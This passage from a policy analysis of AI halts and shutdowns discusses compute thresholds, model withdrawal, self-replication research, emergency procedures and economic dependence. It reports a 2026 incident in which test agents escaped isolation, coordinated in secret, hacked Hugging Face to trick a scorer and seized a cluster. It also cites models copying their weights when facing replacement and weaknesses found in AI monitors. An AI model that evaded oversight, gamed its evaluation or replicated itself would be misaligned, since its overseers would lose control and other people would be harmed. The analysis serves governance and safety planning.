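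A follower can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which took 3 per cent as much computation to train as the model it imitated and kept 97 per cent of its capabilities. In Scher's data, one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher than another released seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth as much computation to train.

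Which rate applies to a halt depends on whether someone has already trained a dangerous model when it begins, because distillation needs an existing model to imitate. If nobody has, the frontier rate is the better guide to when a small cluster could produce the first one. If someone has, the catch-up rates apply, and 16 chips might match a 10²⁷ FLOP model within two or three years, but a ban on new training would already have come too late. The sixtyfold figure is therefore mainly a reason to stop early, and is weaker evidence of how long an early halt would last.

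Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, has since raised his estimate. In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, he guesses that the computing power requirement falls about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range of 2- to 50-fold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which was clearly false. Ho reports a calculation by Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth.

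### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even a threefold rate may be too high if training runs have stopped growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various improvements to see how much computation each saved. Most made less than a twofold difference.

The big exception was the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. It needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 2023 training budgets, about 10²² FLOP, and estimated a 352-fold advantage.

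One estimate is that training methods became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For small training runs, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

If this is right, a lot of measured progress came from developers spending more on ideas they already had. If nobody had improved on the transformer since 2017 but training runs had kept growing, the transformer's lead over the LSTM would still have widened every year. A study that used the LSTM as its baseline would have recorded this as steady algorithmic progress.

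The evidence is suggestive but limited. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not run any experiments on training data.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the effects of both data and recipes for building models. It took one published recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, the 16 chips in the worked example would need 17 years to catch up. The true rate is probably higher, since the experiments were tiny and left out post-training and text written by other AI models.

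*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post whose author claims no expertise in training language models, supports a similar conclusion. It compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with nanochat, a program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73. The author attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold reduction, spread over seven years, averages slightly less than 2-fold a year.

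### What happens to progress when computing power stops growing

If efficiency gains depend on scale, a cap on training runs prevents larger models and also some of the gains that would have weakened the cap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that a hard cap would therefore work better than people had assumed, and that a ban on research would be less necessary. The same reasoning counts against plans that would let computing power grow while governments suppress research, because good methods are hard to miss with enough computation. For example, at today's scale even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

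Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a model in which progress slows as soon as computing power does. They write the rate of improvement as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of training methods and E is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. The constant β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. In the long run, the percentage growth of A is proportional to the percentage growth of E. If E grows half as fast, so does efficiency.

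If E stops growing, efficiency keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. With β = 1, for example, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year. If it was tripling annually when E stopped growing, it would be about 9 times higher seven years later, compared with about 2,200 times higher if the tripling had continued.

This result depends on the assumption that computing power, not the number of researchers, limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI software without extra hardware. In a version of their model that includes labour, efficiency can keep growing as long as the research workforce does. The Scher agreement would let people keep using existing models, and any model good enough to do AI research would add to that workforce. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers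 to be far less effective in that case.

Sixteen H100s are a small cluster for an inspector but not for this kind of research. In a year, they could do nearly 40 times the computation at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer has a 352-fold advantage. A hidden project would already benefit from the best-known method that depends on scale. The cap would deny it only future methods whose benefits appear in still larger runs.

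Better data would help a hidden project too. Patel and Han found their gains in experiments small enough for a single H100 to run in a few hours, and they suspect that selecting data carefully matters most for small models. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Governments that wanted to restrict only the most important research might have to start with work on data.

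A hidden project would probably not have the best methods, though. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that some developers need up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability, partly because the leaders keep techniques to themselves. In the worked example, needing 61 times as much computation would add 3.7 years at g = 3. Theft or a few well-informed recruits could remove much of this disadvantage.

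Limits on computing power would probably erode more slowly during a halt than they do now. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic for a halt that begins well before anyone can train a dangerous model. But MIRI wants to be able to keep a halt in place for decades, and even Patel and Han's slow rate gives only 17 years.

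Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress. Steady progress would give governments time to tighten the limits, but they might get no warning of another invention like the transformer.

### Running a model for longer

A developer can also improve a model's performance without training a larger one, by letting the finished model use more computation on each problem, for instance to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. This is called inference scaling. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such "reasoning" models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. In the worked example, another gain of that size would bring the date forward by 2.1 years at g = 3.

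Of the two Qwen models Scher compares, the later one cost much less to train but more to run, because it wrote far longer answers.

A training threshold does not count this extra computation. The Scher agreement would limit the additional training that teaches a model to reason, but its definition of restricted training methods excludes methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, such as a better prompt. Someone with an existing model could therefore let it work for longer without breaking the training limits.

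Barnett suggests that a dangerous amount of inference might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. Scher's post is less reassuring, because it cites research in which language models wrote working software exploits for about $24 each, an amount that would deter few criminals.

Running costs are falling as well. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the price of achieving a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with an open-weight model has fallen 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. A task that needs a monitored data centre today may soon not need one. Governments might then have to check what people use models for, which the Scher agreement tries to avoid.

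### Is computation the right thing to limit?

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose limiting computation instead because governments can measure it in advance.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that computing thresholds are becoming harder to set because some algorithmic improvements work at any scale, so capabilities can rise a good deal even below a government's limit. In tests on a model with 165 million weights, three such improvements together cut the computation needed by a factor of 3.5. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. A threshold set just below Llama's total would have missed DeepSeek's model.

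When developers distill a large model into a small one, they usually count only the computation used to train the small one. The small model can therefore fall far below a threshold even though its abilities depend on a training run far above it.

Regulators can respond by revising the threshold. Under the Scher agreement, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could block it. Inspectors would also get some evidence of how quickly methods were improving from the medium-sized runs they monitored, but they would learn much less about progress inside hidden clusters.

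### Leaders and followers

Better methods help the leading developers as well as those trying to catch up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training an image recognition program to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test. This cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to cheaper chips and better algorithms. Many more people could afford a program of that quality, which the paper calls the access effect. But anyone willing to spend $1,000 in 2021 could train a better one, which it calls the performance effect.

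As long as both effects last, the developers with the most computing power stay ahead and are likely to discover dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, by overseeing a few large companies. The delay before others catch up gives governments a chance to prepare, perhaps by using the leading developers' models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that such preparation may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

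A halt would upset this arrangement, because the leaders would have to stop while hidden projects kept improving. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar effect in fields where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders have little to gain and smaller developers can catch up. During a halt, governments could not count on having a newer and stronger model than a hidden cluster's. But they would still have all the models trained before the halt, and far more chips to run them on.

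## Can a model be withdrawn once copies are outside its developer's hands?

The US government could withdraw Fable 5 because Anthropic controlled the weights. Once other people have copies of a model, a government has to find every copy to withdraw it, and it cannot prove that it has found them all.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem. During training, a developer keeps many copies of the weights on different chips and regularly saves the partly trained model, so copies and near-copies are already on many machines by the time training ends. Even with tamper-proof logs of the whole run, someone might extract the weights from the hardware itself. The developer could do this much more easily than an outsider, and a company told to destroy its most valuable product has a motive to keep a copy.

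Copies can also be sent quickly. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Barnett thinks that if a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should monitor what the developer runs and watch for leaks. But this would miss any copy that left before the monitoring began.

Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it because it takes far less computation. A running model needs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, a third as many as in training. It also processes far fewer tokens, since an answer may be only a thousand tokens long, while developers train on trillions. For a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data, training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the training run takes as much computation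 as 30 billion answers.

Memory is the main constraint on running a copy of a model, and the 16 H100s that the Scher agreement would leave unmonitored have just enough for a one-terabyte model. To stop people from running a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor much smaller clusters and either look for prohibited uses or check that the chips ran only approved models. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult.

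### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

When a new capability first appears in a model that one company controls, governments can still withdraw it. They lose that option when someone releases an open-weight model with the same capability. In late 2026, the lag between the two releases is measured in months, though it varies by task.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared open and closed models on breaking into a deliberately weak server and setting up a working copy of an AI model there. The table leaves out attempts that a model refused.

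| Model | Released | Weights | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Closed | 6 per cent |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 0 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Closed | 16 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 81 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Closed | 33 per cent |
| Qwen3.6-27B | By May 2026 | Open | 33 per cent |

By May 2026, an open-weight Qwen model that runs on a single chip had matched OpenAI's model from March and done better than Anthropic's from the previous November, though it was still far behind Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough, because each rate comes from a few dozen attempts and the difference between 16 and 33 per cent could be chance. The closed models also ran in different software, and they copied another Qwen model's weights because they had no access to their own.

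On some tasks there may be no lag. Moonshot, which is known for open-weight releases, already had a model that could find the flaws behind the Fable 5 suspension. Theft of a frontier model's weights would also remove the lag immediately.

Governments have more time to prepare if they know what companies are testing before release. Barnett warns that a company could otherwise train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

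### Can models copy themselves?

A downloaded model normally needs a person to run it. Researchers have been testing whether a model could obtain computing power, install its own weights and keep running without one.

In 2025, AI models could not yet replicate themselves on their own. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on the separate skills that self-replication requires. The models could rent cloud computers but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which has results up to the third quarter of 2025, found that several of these skills were improving, though only in simplified settings.

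By May 2026, open-weight models could copy themselves from machine to machine in a laboratory. In one run by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and produced working copies in the United States, Finland and India, each made by the one before. The run took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. Each copy had its own weights, so switching off the first machine would not have stopped the others.

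The targets were easy, each with one known type of flaw and no defences. The researchers had also told the models to copy themselves, so the experiment measured their ability to do so, not their inclination. One of the Qwen models refused in 77 of 124 attempts. Air and colleagues cite earlier research on inclination, in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning they would be replaced.

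The latest tests concern much smaller machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a post by Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the full sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

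They expect the number of copies of such a system to double every few days. If the number doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two months. Police took down the Emotet botnet by seizing its control servers, but a model that carried its own weights would not need control servers.

Critics say these experiments do not show self-replication, partly because the model in charge ran on a different machine, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the tests also left out some security steps. The objection is fair, but Zhou and Freeman are making a forecast, not claiming that small models can already self-replicate.

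*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that a large model could not spread secretly today because it needs so much computing power that people would easily notice, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Models small enough to hide are currently less capable, and Barnett notes that a system could spread widely without being able to do much harm. Governments would lose control when a single model was both small enough to hide and capable enough to be dangerous.

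AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer uses it to trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

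In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of control during a test of how well several models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company had never released was mainly responsible.

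| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | One team noticed such activity in late May, but the warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal service, then rebuilt their message board | Security staff repaired the service, which happened to wipe the first board, and testing resumed |
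| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed a breach |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert prompted OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents, told Hugging Face and went public |

METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 of them had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents could already produce the test's answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to get past. Some agents refused to take part, and a few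 tried to stop the others from transferring private data.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

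The alert on 19 July came 68 days after the first message and eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face. Once OpenAI knew, it could stop the agents by ending the tests, because it controlled the computers running the model. It then quarantined the model's weights and delayed its frontier training runs. OpenAI could not have stopped the same agents this way if someone had been running them from a copy of the weights on rented servers. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to have comparable capabilities soon.

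### Emergency procedures inside companies

OpenAI already had monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not use them in these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.

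OpenAI's responders have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm when they receive one of the most severe alerts. If they cannot, they must pause the activity. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

Pausing a model within half an hour may be fast enough for some threats. In the experiment that went from Canada to India, each new copy took about 54 minutes on average, so a pause within 30 minutes of a prompt alert would have come before the first copy was finished. But the 30 minutes begin only when staff receive the alert, and in July they received it days too late.

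Axios reports that other companies have different arrangements. Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether AI monitors can detect sabotage. When they detect it, the company can delay risky actions and alert staff. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in this monitoring, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, one agent or a customer's entire account, and block the credentials an agent needs.

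### Measures of last resort

If a dangerous system had already spread around the world, governments would have to consider far more destructive measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study (Vermeer 2025), examines three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, assuming that the system threatens an imminent catastrophe. It leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer would prefer if officials knew where the system was.

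One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

Vermeer lists four assumptions that would all have to hold for this to work:

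- The pulses would disable enough of the equipment the AI depends on.
- The United States would have enough suitable warheads and ways to deliver them.
- The damage would harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back.
- Other nuclear powers would not respond with their own weapons.

He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, so a lot of data centres might survive. The pulse could damage the electricity grid more than the chips, and other countries might well mistake the explosions for a nuclear first strike.

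Shutting down the global internet would be less violent but very hard, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. The United States has the most influence over the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers are American. But if the system were shut down, stored copies of its records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

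A third option is to fight AI with specialised AI. One kind of program would spread widely and use up the computing power the rogue system needed, while another would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they are still highly speculative. A program under strict human control might lose to an opponent without such limits, but removing that control might turn the program into a second rogue system. However, a government could give its program entire data centres to run on, while the rogue system might have to steal computing power.

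Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. That conclusion applies to the worst case, in which the system is everywhere and one country acts alone. Governments that had agreed on a plan beforehand could use many local measures at once, with less damage.

### What officials could not settle in a simulation

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a RAND exercise that put the same crisis to four groups. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and most of the rest were analysts. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have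 spread around the world.

At first the participants could not tell who was behind the attack, and the responses they preferred for each suspect were incompatible. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks.

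Even after learning the cause, participants did not know which systems to shut down, whether the government could do it, or how much harm a shutdown would cause. They also did not know the AI's goals or how to counterattack. Some thought the public might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The July breach raised a milder version of the same problem, because a government that wanted to stop the attack on 17 July might not have known which company to call. That day, one day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI discovered three days later that its own agents were responsible.

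The exercise is better evidence about gaps in planning than about the danger itself, because its designers decided how far the agents had spread. It also records what participants wanted to have, but it did not test whether those things would have worked.

### What governments would need ready beforehand

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A shutdown plan is useful only if control can still be regained. Otherwise, people would have to rely on protections they had already built, so Gruetzemacher calls for immediate investment in making society harder for an AI to attack.

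For incidents that officials could still contain, participants in the RAND exercise wanted a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar model and trace who had made or launched it. AI companies have much of the expertise, so governments would probably need agreements with them beforehand. Governments would also need arrangements with the companies, many of them foreign, that make vehicles, robots and industrial equipment, to shut down selected machines without stopping the rest. Some participants thought the shutdown switches should be physical, in case the attacker had taken over the software.

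Participants also wanted communications that would still work if ordinary networks were compromised, and a private channel to Beijing. They identified several steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care in case containment failed.

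Earlier warning would make all of this easier. Barnett recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly inspectors based inside AI companies. If mandatory reporting had covered unapproved internet access during testing, OpenAI might have had to report the problem about six weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends better security for model weights and training methods. Security is especially important because the shutdown orders in the pending AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to thieves or anyone else holding a copy.

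Some of these preparations, particularly backup payment systems and physical switches in vehicles, could take years, while open-weight models are only months behind private ones. If governments wait to start until a private model demonstrates a dangerous capability, they will probably still be unprepared when anyone can download a model with the same capability.

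## Will governments still be willing to pay the price of a shutdown?

A government could know where a dangerous system runs, have the legal power to stop it and still leave it on because too many people rely on it. Growing dependence can therefore end a government's control in practice even while a shutdown remains technically possible.

Barnett lists five political developments that could weaken governments' will to act: dependence on AI and public support for it, the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspection, weak deterrence, and changes in world politics. Barnett considers dependence and changes in world politics difficult to reverse, and the other three reversible. But algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. A government may therefore regain the will to act, perhaps after a serious accident, when it is too late for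 it to do so effectively.

### How dependence could weaken a state's will

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. They suspect that governments and economies serve people more because states need them than because of voting and consumer choice, the more visible reasons. Citizens pay taxes, staff ministries and fight wars, and soldiers and police can refuse an order. Countries that live mainly on oil revenue partly show what happens when a state needs its citizens less. Their governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and they face less pressure from taxpayers. If AI systems did most of the work, any state could be in a similar position, with most of its revenue coming from AI profits.

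Competition would drive each step toward relying on AI. A firm that insists on human supervision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers and officials may fear a rival that has automated both. Politicians might keep the formal power to decide but ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Such a government would probably need advice from those systems to plan a shutdown.

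Kulveit and colleagues argue that state intervention can move the problem rather than solve it. If a government taxed AI profits and paid its citizens an income, they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. The more economic value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. If only some countries adopted limits, the strongest economies might be the ones whose people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

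The argument depends on AI being different from earlier automation. When machines took over weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, people moved into other work, so labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could replace human thinking so broadly that people would have little other work to move into. They give no date for this, and they list where the tipping points lie as a research question.

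*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a halt would interrupt. The argument therefore gives governments reason to expect that acting will become harder the longer they wait, but it doesn't settle whether they could act now.

### How much the American economy relies on AI

The United States still depends fairly little on AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, found that adoption was growing rapidly, but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all and its effects on jobs and productivity appeared small. If every AI service had stopped that month, most firms could presumably have gone back to working as they did a year or two earlier.

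Dependence on the boom in building data centres is different, because construction supports growth whether or not anyone finds the finished product useful. Estimates of its importance vary widely. *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from the investment firm Apollo, attributes about 1.3 percentage points of the US economy's roughly 2 per cent growth over three quarters to AI investment. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, reported a similar calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman for the first half of 2025.

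Furman has since published a much lower estimate in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), which uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to simulate the economy without the boom. The paper estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small mainly because American companies import most of the equipment. The economy was also already close to full employment, so in the model the extra demand raises interest rates, which hold back housing and other investment. UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from University of Hawaii economists, who think the country would not be in recession without the boom.

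The simulation is the better guide to the price of a halt, because it allows for how the rest of the economy would adjust. It is only one model, as Furman says, and it leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. But if it is roughly right, losing the whole boom would make the United States about 0.6 per cent poorer, which is a bearable price for avoiding a serious danger. The loss would probably come faster than the gain did, though, and about half of it would come through the stock market, where voters with savings would notice it immediately. A president deciding whether to act might also have read only the 65 per cent figure, and so overestimate the loss.

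The price of a shutdown is likely to rise. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6 per cent of American GDP a year, a larger share of the economy than the railway, highway and telecommunications booms took.

### How long the Pentagon took to remove Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department set out to remove Claude, an AI model that it relied on in wartime. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

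Officials knew that replacing Anthropic would take time. In mid-February, while the Pentagon and the company were still negotiating, a senior official said that any break would require "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology, but the order gave them six months to phase out existing systems, according to *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Taft. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk in early March.

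The military kept using Claude in operations against Iran after the order, according to CBS News reporting cited in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other tools (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

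According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, exchanging one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who use it takes far longer. Much of the surrounding software also had to change. Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and helping select targets, used prompts and automated procedures that its developers had built with Claude, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. One contractor's chief executive expected that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

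Some staff also resisted by "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated procedures with Claude, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle. Staff who complied sometimes went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported.

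On 10 September, 195 days after the president's order, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The six months had already run out, but if Michael's figures are right, the Pentagon moved much faster than the contractor had predicted.

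The government was also defending its legal authority throughout. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic by ordering other agencies and contractors to cut ties with it (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). However, the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and a month later an appeals court in a separate case upheld Anthropic's blacklisting from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

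After the June directive, Anthropic took only hours to cut off Fable 5, which customers had used for three days. But the Pentagon needed more than half a year to replace a model that its staff had built their work around. Anthropic could have ended the Pentagon's access within hours too, if the government had been prepared to go without the model.

An emergency shutdown would probably go faster than this. The dispute was about contract terms, and many of the people who had to carry out the order thought it was pointless. They would have had less reason to delay if they had believed Claude was dangerous. The Pentagon also chose a six-month timetable and was fighting a war during part of that period.

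But the Pentagon only exchanged one company's AI for another's. Doing without AI would have been much harder. Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake, and the department now wants several. Having several will make it easier to withdraw any one of them, but it won't help a government that needs to withdraw them all. It may also encourage staff to hand more of their work to AI, since they no longer have to worry about losing one supplier.

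### Companies and their customers

AI companies have reasons to oppose a halt. Barnett notes that their leaders tend to believe strongly in the benefits of advanced AI and to stand to gain enormously from it. The companies already lobby against regulation, and Barnett expects them to use their own models to influence public opinion. In one documented case, an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics.

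Kulveit and colleagues add that this kind of influence can reinforce itself, because a company can use its profits to win favourable policy, which then raises its profits. The tobacco industry did this for decades, shaping the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies may need to persuade fewer people, because a finance minister has reason to protect the companies without being asked if household savings depend on their share prices.

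Companies don't always resist restraint. Anthropic, for example, has argued that developers and governments may need mechanisms, agreed in advance, for slowing or halting frontier development. Nor do governments always give in to companies, as the Pentagon showed when it broke with Anthropic despite considerable disruption to its own work. But the Pentagon did so to remove limits on how it could use AI, so the episode is poor evidence that a government would accept the same disruption to restrain AI.

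Public support for AI could rise or fall. Barnett expects it to grow if AI takes over dangerous jobs, contributes to medical breakthroughs or becomes a companion in people's private lives. Companies may also win support by promising future benefits. Job losses and criminal misuse would reduce support. The experience of Pentagon staff suggests that people can strongly defend a tool after using it for only a few months. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

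### The fear of stopping alone

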